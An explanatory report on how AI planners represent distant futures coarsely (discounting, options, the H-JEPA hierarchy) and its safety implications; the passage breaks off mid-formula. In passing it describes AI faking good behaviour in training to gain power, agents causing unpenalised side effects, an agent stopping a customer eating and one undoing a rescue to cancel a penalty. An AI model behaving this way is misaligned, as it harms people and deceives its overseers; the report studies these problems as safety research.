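# Coarse representation of distant futures in AI planning and its safety implications

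## What it means to plan with a coarse picture of the future

An AI agent plans when it predicts the results of its possible actions and uses those predictions to choose among them. The further ahead it looks, the more it has to predict, so eventually it has to describe distant events only in outline, give them less weight, or leave them out. Researchers in AI safety disagree about which of these approaches makes an agent safer. Most of the vocabulary needed to follow their disagreement comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns how to act from numerical rewards.

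### States, actions, rewards

Poole and Mackworth (2023) give the example of a robot that carries coffee around an office in *Agent Design Space*, a chapter of their AI textbook. At any moment the robot is in some *state*, which is a full description of its situation, including where it is, how much charge its battery holds, whether the cup in its gripper is full and who is in the corridor. In each state it can take certain *actions*, such as rolling forward or turning. Each action brings a *reward*, a number that the designers assign to what happens, such as +10 for delivering coffee, −50 for a flat battery and 0 for most other events. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A *world model* predicts how likely each possible next state is if the robot takes a given action in its current state. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the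 current state is assumed to contain everything about the past that affects the future.

The computation needed to plan in full detail grows very quickly. *The value of abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) points out that each further step multiplies the number of plans to evaluate. If the robot has four possible actions at every step, it has about a million different ten-step plans and about a trillion twenty-step plans. The number of states multiplies too. Each yes-or-no fact about the office can double it, so thirty such facts can distinguish more than a billion states.

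### How far ahead an agent looks

What the agent tries to maximise is usually the *discounted return*. If the rewards still to come are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count for nearly as much as near ones. Some of the reasons for discounting are purely mathematical. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, an endless future still has a finite value, and the standard planning algorithms come with strong guarantees of convergence. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, offers a more intuitive reading, on which γ is the agent's chance of surviving each step. A reward a hundred steps away is then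 worth less because the agent may not be there to collect it.

With a discount factor of γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), the same total as 1/(1−γ) steps without discounting. This number of steps serves as the agent's *planning horizon*.

| γ | Horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Steps holding half the total weight | Steps holding 99% of it | Weight of a reward delayed by 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
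| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 0.90 |

The horizon is a rule of thumb, and in all three rows more than a third of the total weight lies beyond it. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, instead defines the horizon as the number of steps that hold half the weight, and Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the number that hold all but a share ε, which the analyst picks. For a constant γ close to 1, the three definitions differ by a roughly constant multiple, so the choice matters little.

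The length of a time step matters much more, and a discount factor quoted without it gives almost no information about how far ahead an agent looks. With γ = 0.999, a robot that chooses an action ten times a second looks 100 seconds ahead, while one that chooses once an hour looks about six weeks ahead. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) gives a financial example in which different discount factors produce the same horizon. For a portfolio that managers rebalance daily, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 trading days, or 20 weeks, and γ = 0.95 gives the same horizon for one they rebalance weekly.

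### Three ways of being coarse

A *coarse representation* merges situations or moments that a finer one would keep separate. Suppose that on Monday morning the coffee robot has to plan through to Friday. It has three ways to make the planning manageable.

An agent can plan in longer steps. A robot's plan can then consist of perhaps a dozen errands, such as fetching coffee from the kitchen, cleaning lab B and recharging, instead of thousands of motor commands for its wheels. Researchers call this *temporal abstraction*, and they call the packaged courses of action *options*. The discount factor must change with the length of the step. If one long step replaces five short ones with γ = 0.99, the long step needs a γ of 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. An agent that kept 0.99 would accidentally become five times as patient.

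A model can also keep fewer features of each state. For Thursday, the robot's model might record which floor the robot will be on and whether its battery will be charged, but leave out the people in the corridor and the level of coffee in the cup. States that match on the recorded features then count as one, which is called *state abstraction*. Ho and colleagues illustrate it with a hiker who thinks of being "west of the river", which covers many exact positions. The plan cannot take into account what the model leaves out. If the model doesn't record the condition of the carpet, a plan's effect on the carpet won't make the plan look better or worse unless it also changes a feature the model keeps.

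Or the robot can plan in detail up to some cut-off and put a single number on everything after it. It might work out Monday step by step and then score the state in which Monday ends: 40 if it is charged and in its dock, 5 if it is stranded on the stairs. With a cut-off after n steps, the estimate of the return becomes

G ≈ R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿV(Sₙ)

where V(Sₙ) is the summary value of the state reached at the cut-off. Chess programs have long worked like this, as Hutter notes in the 2006 paper: they search a limited number of moves ahead and add a rough score for the final position. The summary value can be very accurate, but it contains no events. Nothing in the number 40 records what the robot will be doing on Thursday.

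Real designs mix planning horizons. Poole and Mackworth's robot, for example, can have one horizon for the low-level module that runs indefinitely to keep the machine stable, and another for the higher level that schedules the day's errands.

### What coarseness is not

People tend to confuse coarseness with three other properties of an agent, and safety arguments often switch from one property to another.

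The discount factor γ sets how much weight an agent gives the future, not how finely it describes things. Poole and Mackworth treat planning horizon and representation as separate dimensions of an agent's design. A robot that plans the whole year in errands with γ close to 1 is coarse and patient, while one that models every turn of its wheels with γ = 0.9 is detailed and impatient. Perfect detail doesn't protect an agent from the effects of impatience. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork in which the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². The return is close to zero when γ is near 0, because the agent barely counts the gain, and when γ is near 1, because the loss cancels the gain. It peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5, and there the agent goes right. The agent can see all the rewards whatever the value of γ, but because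 their weights change, a moderately patient agent takes a gain that a more patient one would refuse.

Uncertainty is also distinct from coarseness. A detailed forecast can be very uncertain, with a separate probability for each of a thousand possible Thursdays, while a coarse one, such as that the office will be closed on Sunday, can be nearly certain. The two are easy to confuse because uncertainty can be a good reason to plan with a shorter horizon. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with learned models, separates the discount factor the agent plans with from the one researchers use to judge its results. When the agent has learned its model from little data, planning with a smaller factor can give better results even when they are judged by the larger one, because errors in the model do more damage over long plans. The best planning horizon grows as the agent gets more data. Such an agent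 may look impatient only because it forecasts distant value poorly, which is *as-if discounting*.

An agent can also use a bare cut-off, giving full weight to everything before a certain step and none to anything after it. This is the summary-value method with the value set to zero for whatever state the agent ends up in. If the cut-off moves forward with the agent, the agent can put off a reward forever, as an example from Hutter's 2006 paper shows. An agent can collect a reward once, on a day of its choosing, and the reward grows from 1/2 on day two to 2/3 on day three and 3/4 on day four. If the agent only ever considers today and tomorrow, it finds each day that tomorrow's reward is larger, so it keeps waiting and never collects anything. An agent with no discount and no final day also never collects, since waiting always increases the reward. With γ = 0.99 and no cut-off, the agent collects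 at around day ten, when another day's growth no longer makes up for the 1% it loses to the delay.

### Tasks, training and goals

"Long-horizon AI" has at least three meanings, and only one concerns what an agent is trying to bring about in the distant future.

Most news about horizons concerns the length of *tasks*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "50% time horizon" for leading models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model runs, which is usually much shorter. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under 2 hours to over 20. The figure also depends heavily on the kind of work. In the same note, METR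 put Claude 4.5 Sonnet at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Time horizons are also a less even scale than they appear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer. These findings concern ability and leave open how much weight a model gives to next year.

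The *training span* is the period after an action in which its consequences can affect how training adjusts the system. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, calls this the "incentivized episode". If training runs from January to July, the span cannot exceed six months, and it may be far shorter. Designers can misjudge its length. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers count each day as a separate episode, so training should favour taking the point. Agents trained with policy gradients, a common method, learned to take it. But some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, ended up passing the points on almost 90% of the time, although their algorithm also ignored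 rewards from later episodes.

The *goal span* is how far into the future outcomes affect the trained agent's choices, and it may differ from the training span. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that trainers reward for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It might learn the goal "get coins in these ten minutes" or the goal "get coins over all time", and the two could score equally well in training. Training puts some pressure against the longer goal by penalising it whenever it yields fewer coins within the ten minutes, but whether that pressure is enough is an open question. A model may also track time in its own units, such as clicks, and a habit of finishing within 100 clicks puts no clear limit on hours or days.

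For the coffee robot, the three could easily differ. The errand might take a person five minutes, training might reward the robot for results up to the end of its shift, and the robot might have learned to keep the kitchen stocked indefinitely.

### Four views and five questions

Four views of how AI systems should treat the distant future run through the literature. One favours planning it in outline and filling in the detail as it approaches. Another asks for detailed attention to remote harm, and in particular to *side effects*, the changes an agent causes that its objective does not mention. A more restrictive view would keep AI systems from optimising far ahead at all, for instance by training them only on the reward for their current step. And some hold that the distant future is too unpredictable for any agent to gain much by planning for it. The views overlap in places, and they part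 over five questions:

- When can an agent drop distant detail without changing what it decides now?
- Does forecasting the distant future coarsely amount to discounting it?
- Do longer horizons lead agents to seek power, in the sense of the ability to achieve many different goals?
- If they do, does a coarse view of the future weaken the incentive?
- Can a plan in outline keep sight of the harm it might do?

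## The case for planning the distant future in outline

One argument for planning in outline is that it leaves far fewer plans to consider. Suppose the coffee robot can take any of four actions at each step and needs a plan 40 steps long. It has 4⁴⁰ plans to choose from, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 38 million years. If the robot instead chooses among four options that each take ten steps, such as going to the kitchen or returning to the dock, a 40-step plan consists of four choices, and there are only 4⁴, or 256, possible plans.

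The comparison slightly overstates the savings from using options, because it leaves out the work of finding the ten steps inside each one. But each leg can be searched separately, so the totals add rather than multiply. A ten-step leg has about a million possible sequences, so searching all four legs covers about four million. A robot that plans only the next leg in detail needs to search only about a million at a time, and by the time it plans Thursday's legs it will know more about Thursday's corridors. However, the 256 plans may not include a good one. If the best plan has the robot turn round halfway to the kitchen, the search will miss it, because all 256 plans are made up of completed errands.

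A second reason is that prediction errors accumulate when a world model looks one step ahead at a time, because it feeds each prediction into the next. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent and never cancel out, it gets all 40 steps right only 67% of the time. A model that jumps ten steps at once makes only four predictions, so it does better overall if each jump is right more than about 90% of the time. A jump may well be easier to predict than the steps inside it. For example, a model can predict that a robot will end up in the kitchen without predicting which floor tiles it will cross. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) give both reasons for building planners that work at several timescales.

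Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make the same case in *ExoPredicator* with an everyday example. Someone planning a flight abroad thinks about tickets, connections and borders, and doesn't have to settle the colour of the aeroplane. Without this kind of abstraction, they argue, long-range planning would be intractable, because the planner would have to simulate every minor detail.

These researchers' argument matters for safety, though none of them set out to make agents safer. If they are right, any agent that plans far ahead will have to do so mostly in outline.

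### Options and the models that predict them

Planning in long steps requires an exact account of what a long step is. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, supplied the standard one. An option has three parts:

- an *initiation set*, which contains the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs;
- a *termination condition*, which gives, for every state, the probability that the option stops there.

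An option for opening a door has an initiation set of states in which there is a door, a policy for reaching for the knob and turning it, and a termination condition that is met when the door is open. An ordinary action also counts as an option, one that always stops after one step, so a planner can mix longer tasks and single movements in the same plan.

To plan with an option, the agent needs a model of what the option will do. The *multi-time model* predicts two quantities for an option o that starts in state s. One is the reward the agent can expect to collect along the way, with the usual discounting:

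r(s, o) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ]

Here k is the number of steps the option turns out to take, and E denotes an average over everything that might happen. The other quantity combines where the option ends with how late it ends:

p(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ × (probability that the option ends in s′ after k steps)

Suppose the robot takes 8 steps to reach its charger if the lift is waiting and 12 if it isn't, with equal chances, and that γ is 0.9. The model's entry for the charger is then ½ × 0.9⁸ + ½ × 0.9¹², or about 0.356. The robot is certain to reach the charger, so the entry is below 1 only because of the delay. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, use a simpler model that discounts by the average duration. It gives 0.9¹⁰ for the charger, or about 0.349, which is close enough here, but the approximation gets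 worse as the possible durations spread out. Both models leave out what happens between the start and end of the option, except for its effect on the reward.

The Bellman equation, which underlies most planning in reinforcement learning, needs hardly any change. For single actions, it sets the value of a state equal to the best available total of immediate reward and discounted future value:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

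For options it becomes

V(s) = max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

The equation has no separate γ because the option's model already includes it. An agent can therefore compare a three-step option with a thirty-step one without separately adjusting the discount factor. The usual planning algorithm also works here. It starts with a guess at every state's value and applies the equation repeatedly until the values converge.

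Precup and Sutton, in *Multi-time Models for Temporally Abstract Planning*, a short paper from 1997, had asked what a model must be like for a planner to use it safely in this equation. Their answer includes a condition they call *non-overpromising*. If V* is the best value truly achievable from each state, then the model must satisfy

r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V*(s′) ≤ V*(s)

In other words, adding the option to the planner's choices can't make any state look better than it is. Precup and Sutton proved that every accurate multi-time model meets the condition. Sutton and colleagues concluded from the theory that if the models of the options are correct, the agent will achieve, on average, the value its plan predicts. They add that planners that merge states generally have no such guarantee, even with correct models. Much of the trouble with dropping detail comes from lacking this guarantee.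 Even with options, the agent may achieve less than the best value possible with single actions.

Sutton and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent could move up, down, left or right, but a third of the time it slipped in one of the other directions. In each room it also had two ready-made options, one for walking to each of the room's hallways. At first only the goal had a nonzero value, and each pass of the Bellman equation spread value outwards from it. With single moves, value spread one cell per pass, so most cells were still at zero after two passes. With the hallway options and the goal in a hallway, two passes were enough to value every cell accurately.

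That test was about as favourable to options as possible, since they led straight to the goal. When the researchers put the goal in the middle of a room, a planner with only hallway options could never solve the task completely. A planner that also had single-cell steps worked outwards cell by cell until it reached a hallway, continued room by room, and had nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth pass. Sutton and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that adding options can slow planning down if the planner's first guesses at the values are too high.

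An agent also doesn't have to finish an option. At every step it can compare the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switch if that looks better. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent which follows this rule does at least as well as one that always finishes its options. This supports planning in outline, because the agent can plan in long steps without having to complete each one. If the robot sets off for the kitchen and finds the corridor blocked, it can choose a different option.

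### H-JEPA: learning what to leave out

Researchers had chosen the hallways as stopping points in the four rooms. Options also don't make the description of each state any less detailed. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris point out that an agent choosing among long courses of action can use a much smaller description, as long as it still shows which options the agent can start and where each will lead. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a paper on a system that learns such descriptions from images, with a coarser one for each timescale.

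A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, is a world model that predicts a compressed description of the next image, typically a list of a few hundred numbers, instead of the image itself. The space of possible descriptions is its *latent space*. H-JEPA stacks up to four such models, each with its own latent space. In the simulated tests, the bottom level predicted 5 basic time steps ahead at a time, and the levels above it predicted 10, 20 and 40 steps ahead. Each upper level re-encodes the description it receives from the level below and summarises two of that level's actions as one coarse action.

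H-JEPA learns which details to drop during training. Each level encodes the present situation, predicts its encoding one of its own steps later, and compares that prediction with the actual encoding. Training adjusts both the encoder and the predictor to reduce the error, so the encoder can learn to keep what the level can predict over its own step and leave out what it can't. The encoder could also eliminate the error by giving every image the same encoding, so Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that forces the encodings to spread out.

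Planning starts at the top level, where the user supplies a picture of the goal. This level searches for a sequence of coarse actions that it predicts will end close to the goal in its own latent space. The first state on that path becomes the subgoal for the level below, which looks for a couple of shorter steps that reach it. That level passes on a subgoal of its own, and so on until the bottom level produces motor commands. The robot acts for ten basic time steps, takes a new picture and plans again from the top, so it only ever works out the nearest part of the plan in detail.

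The largest gain came in Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal that an expert policy reaches in about 80 time steps. Zhang and colleagues gave each system 50 tasks and averaged the results over three training runs. The first results column below gives the full planner's success rate. The second gives each model's best result when the bottom level planned alone but measured its distance from the goal in the latent space of a higher level.

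| Levels | Full planner | Bottom level alone, with a higher level's measure of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | – |
| 2 | 39% | 31% |
| 3 | 73% | 22% |
| 4 | 63% | 27% |

The three-level planner raised success from 18% to 73% and used less computation for planning than the single-level one. A fourth level didn't help further.

Part of the improvement comes from a better measure of distance. In the bottom level's latent space, almost every place far from the goal looks equally far from it, so the planner cannot measure its progress. At the higher levels, the distance changes smoothly along the corridors. The last column of the table suggests that this accounts for more than half of the gain with two levels but very little of it with three, where most of the gain must come from planning with subgoals. These estimates are rough because each row is a separately trained model.

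Subgoals alone aren't enough either. Zhang and colleagues compared H-JEPA with HWM, a hierarchy that also plans at several timescales but uses a single latent space for all of them. With three levels, H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often in the maze, which implies a rate of roughly 40% for HWM. Its lead was smaller on a task of picking up and placing a cube, and the two performed about equally well on the other two simulated tasks. HWM beat the single-level planner on average in all four tasks. The evidence that planning in long steps helps is therefore broader than the evidence for a separate description at each level.

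### What fades at the higher levels

Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recover particular facts from each level's descriptions, to find out what that level had kept. One environment has four rooms, a dot that the agent controls and a second dot that wanders. This distractor moves smoothly but jumps to a random place every 35 steps on average, so a forecast 5 steps ahead usually doesn't span a jump, but one 40 steps ahead usually does. The distractor's position became harder and harder to recover at higher levels, while the agent's position stayed easy to recover at all of them. In the maze, the pose of the robot's legs also became harder to recover at higher levels, but its location remained recoverable.

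Fast-changing features don't fade in every environment. For each one, Zhang and colleagues calculated a *frequency gap*, which is how many times faster the quickest-changing part of the situation varies than the slowest. In the maze, the four rooms and a third environment with a humanoid robot, the gap ranged from 3.1 to 12.7, and the fast-changing features faded at the second level. In two simulated tasks of moving objects and a collection of real robot videos, the gap was only 1.2 to 1.6, and little faded. This is a correlation across six environments, and the researchers note that fast motion can be easy to predict if it is regular. A detail that a level predicts poorly may also still be important, especially if it is a possible harm.

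The real videos revealed a weakness in training on prediction alone. They come from DROID, a dataset in which people operate robot arms by remote control, and the room, lighting and objects change between recordings. Within a recording, the room is much easier to predict than the arm, so a single-level model trained only on prediction learned to describe the room and ignore the robot, and its plans were useless. The researchers fixed this by adding a second training task, working out which action came between two successive descriptions, which requires the model to keep track of the arm. With this task added, the two-level model did better than the single-level one, although the test only measured how closely the planned movements followed a human expert's, and no physical robot carried them out.

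### Where the hierarchy fails

On Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, H-JEPA with three levels performed poorly even with the maximum amount of computation. With two levels, it matched or beat the single-level planner at every amount.

Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is a shortage of training data. Each training clip has to fit inside one recording, and Push-T recordings average only about 125 steps. A single-level model can learn from clips of 16 steps, but a three-level model needs 61 and a four-level model needs 121. In each pass through the data, the three-level model trained on 58% as many examples as the single-level model, and the four-level model trained on 14% as many. HWM needs equally long clips and deteriorated at the same depth, which fits this explanation and is evidence against the separate latent spaces being the cause. The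 explanation also points to a general difficulty for outline planners that learn from experience, because the further ahead a level plans, the fewer complete examples it has.

The kind of experience matters as well as the amount. In a separate maze experiment, the researchers trained the two levels of the system on different recordings. Success reached 67% when the bottom level learned from aimless exploration and the upper level from purposeful walking. When they swapped the recordings, success fell to 2%.

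*WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study from November, examined 30 trained H-JEPA models and found that searching for a plan still took up to 97.7% of the running time. It replaced the search with small networks that propose complete plans, which the original world model then scores. On the longer tasks, this was 9.6 to 18.8 times faster, and success rose by up to 33 percentage points.

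More search did not reliably produce better plans. On Push-T, the original method's plans had a much lower predicted error than the new method's (16.9 against 73.7), but they succeeded less often (42% of attempts against 48%). Li and colleagues suspect that a thorough search can find plans that look good only because the world model mispredicts their results. Planning in outline requires fewer predictions, but each one matters more. Li and colleagues warn that a bad subgoal at the top can misdirect planning at every level below it.

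The scale of these experiments limits what they show about the distant future. A maze walk of 80 time steps is long for a robot planner, but the safety debate is about agents whose plans might run for months or years. The argument from the number of possible plans applies at any length, but none of these tests directly addresses whether a system can learn a good outline of next year.

### Letting a language model propose the outline

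H-JEPA's descriptions are lists of numbers, which people can't read directly. ExoPredicator, a planner for simulated robots by Liang and colleagues, instead describes a situation in symbols that stand for true-or-false statements, such as "the burner is on" or "the jug is full." A language model proposes rules about what causes what, and short programs that check whether each statement is true. A statistical procedure then keeps the statements and rules that best explain the robot's experience, favoring simple ones.

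The rules cover events that carry on without the robot, which ordinary options leave out. After the robot switches on a kettle, it can chop vegetables while the water heats. ExoPredicator's planner skips from one change in the facts to the next, so it jumps from the flick of the switch to the boiling water without tracking the temperature. Built-in skills for picking things up and putting them down supply the fine movements. When a plan fails, the robot can use the experience to improve its outline. In one example, the first plan spills water, and the robot learns new facts and rules that let the next plan succeed.

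In five simulated tabletop environments, the learned outlines made planning fast and carried over to new tasks with more objects and more complicated goals. The system also outperformed a range of alternatives. But the language model only supplied the terms of the outline, and a conventional search algorithm made the plans, so the result is at best indirect evidence about agents in which a language model does the planning.

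### Whether people plan this way

Supporters of outline planning sometimes appeal to how people think. Zhang and colleagues compare their design to the brain's cortex, where some areas respond to slower changes than others. A more familiar appeal is to *construal level theory*, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, socially distant, or unlikely. A year before a friend's wedding, for example, you think about love and smart clothes, but by the day before you are thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

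The theory has inspired hundreds of experiments but has done badly in recent attempts to repeat them. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) had 78 laboratories test 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. For distance in time, they repeated an influential 1998 study by Liberman and Trope that had only 32 participants. People imagine doing something, such as locking a door, either tomorrow or next year, then choose between a concrete description ("putting a key in the lock") and an abstract one ("securing the house").

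The original study found a large difference between the two groups, 0.92 standard deviations. The new study found a difference of 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.16. In the new study, people who imagined next year chose an average of 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.1. The effects of distance in space and of likelihood were even smaller, and their confidence intervals included zero. Social distance had an effect in the direction opposite to the one predicted, but it disappeared when the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions also sounding more positive.

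Calderon and colleagues relied on a single questionnaire, which covers only part of what the theory means by abstraction, and about 17% of participants failed a check of whether they understood the instructions. A different measure might detect more. But the questionnaire is the most widely used in the field, and in an earlier test its scores shifted strongly when researchers directly asked people to think abstractly. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), the summary of a talk at a psychology conference, describes a separate project that repeated 20 randomly chosen published experiments with 6,513 people in total. Nineteen of them failed to replicate.

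Even a strong human habit would be weak evidence about how to build agents. The questionnaire records which words people choose to describe an action, but it doesn't test whether choosing the abstract ones leads to better plans. People can also hold only a few possibilities in working memory at a time, so a habit that suits them might be a poor guide for a machine that can compare millions of sequences. A method that works for the machine also works just as well if people don't use it.

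## The case for detailed attention to remote side effects

An agent that plans only in outline leaves most of the future out of its calculations. Researchers who study side effects consider this dangerous, because an agent has no reason to protect anything that its objective or world model omits. They think an agent whose actions have distant consequences should check for harm in detail, including harm that occurs long after the action.

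*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A robot gets a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, since its reward doesn't depend on the vase. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would also need penalties for shorted sockets, damaged walls and every other kind of damage. An objective that covers one aspect of the environment in effect gives no weight to the others, so an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and most changes would disturb that arrangement.

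World models leave things out, just as objectives do. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that agents in the real world often act on models that omit parts of their environment, and that this is inevitable whether people write the models or machines learn them. If the coffee robot's model left out the carpet, the robot would ignore even an explicit penalty for wetting it.

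### How a coarse plan can hide a loss

The following example, which is original to this report, shows how this can happen with a delayed harm. Suppose the coffee robot can take a shortcut through a server room. It gains 1 unit at each of steps 0 to 9 by doing so, but it drips water on the way, which causes a server to fail at step 40, a loss of 50 units. The discounted gain is 1 + γ + … + γ⁹, and the discounted loss is 50γ⁴⁰.

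| How the robot plans | Gain | Loss it counts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail, γ = 0.9 | 6.51 | 0.74 | Takes the shortcut |
| Full detail, γ = 0.99 | 9.56 | 33.4 | Refuses |
| γ = 0.99, harmful state merged with nine harmless ones | 9.56 | 3.34 | Takes the shortcut |
| γ = 0.99, condition of the server left out | 9.56 | 0 | Takes the shortcut |
| γ = 0.99, plan stops at step 30 | 9.56 | 0 | Takes the shortcut |

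With full detail, the decision depends only on the robot's patience and changes at a γ of about 0.956. In the other three cases, a patient robot makes the same choice as an impatient one. When the model merges the failed server with nine harmless situations at equal weight, it gives all ten the average loss of 5. Even a robot that didn't discount at all would then accept the shortcut, because it would compare a gain of 10 with a loss of 5. At γ = 0.99, merging the harmful situation with three harmless ones is enough to change the decision.

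Merging also causes the opposite mistake. A harmless errand that ends in one of the other nine situations now appears to cause a loss of 3.34, so the robot would turn it down if the gain were smaller than that. The average is wrong here because the shortcut always leads to the harmful situation. It would be right if the robot had no way of knowing which of the ten situations would follow.

Stopping the calculation at step 30 leaves out the loss only if the robot puts no value on what comes afterwards. A good summary value for a server room with water on the floor would account for the loss. But the robot could only have such a value if an earlier calculation or experience had connected the water with the failure.

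### What happens to whatever an objective omits

The omission in the shortcut example happens to do harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when an omission is bound to do harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so no one can raise every attribute forever, and lowering one attribute frees resources for the others. The person can act only through an agent, whose objective includes only some of the L attributes. The agent improves that objective as far as it can.

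As long as an attribute omitted from the agent's objective is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes, and score higher. The agent therefore can't settle on a state until every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this may not be a disaster, since the minimum could be tolerable and the gains elsewhere could be large.

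Their main theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any fixed objective that omits something the person values eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns are a natural way to meet the first condition, because each further unit of a plentiful attribute is then worth less than what the agent gives up to get it.

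Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best allocation sets each to 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each of them to about 7.1 and cuts the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The loss stops there because, in this example, pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the optimisation gradually, true utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell, so a short trial of such a system could look like a success.

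The theorem concerns objectives and doesn't involve delay. It is relevant to coarse planning because an agent that drops well-being from its model of next year will choose among plans for next year as if its objective didn't include well-being. However, the theorem assumes that the agent pursues one fixed objective to the limit. An agent that restores detail to its plan as the date approaches may notice the problem in time, provided it hasn't already done something irreversible.

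Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the set-up can prevent the loss. The first is for the agent to keep every unmentioned attribute at its current level, so that any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. The second is for the person to regularly revise the objective so that it always mentions the attributes that currently matter most. The second change works only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often the person revises the objective, and if the agent is wasteful enough, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

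In economics, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a firm whose AI agent divides its capacity between the firm's business and an unauthorised task with its own score. The agent diverts capacity until diverting another unit would reduce expected business income by as much as it raises the score. The model assumes that an agent's rewards can ignore consequences people care about, so it isn't further evidence that they do.

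### Penalising impact

Designers can't tell an agent to hold every unmentioned attribute fixed if they can't list the attributes. Impact penalties are an attempt to get a similar result without the list. The agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where the *baseline* is a state to compare the present with, the *deviation measure* d gives the size of the difference, and β sets how much the difference matters.

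The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but Amodei and colleagues saw that an agent with this baseline would resist every change, including changes made by other people. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) demonstrated the problem in a simulated sushi restaurant. With two of the three deviation measures tested, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

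Another baseline is *inaction*, the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. This removes the agent's incentive to stop the customer from eating, but it creates a different problem. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to undo the deviation, a behavior researchers call *offsetting*.

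*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent an agent from undoing a rescue after being rewarded for it. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing for that step alone. It is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, so it has nothing to gain by undoing the rescue.

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has to break one vase might as well break a hundred. *Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, takes account of how much the agent has put out of reach:

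d = average over all states s of max( R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0 )

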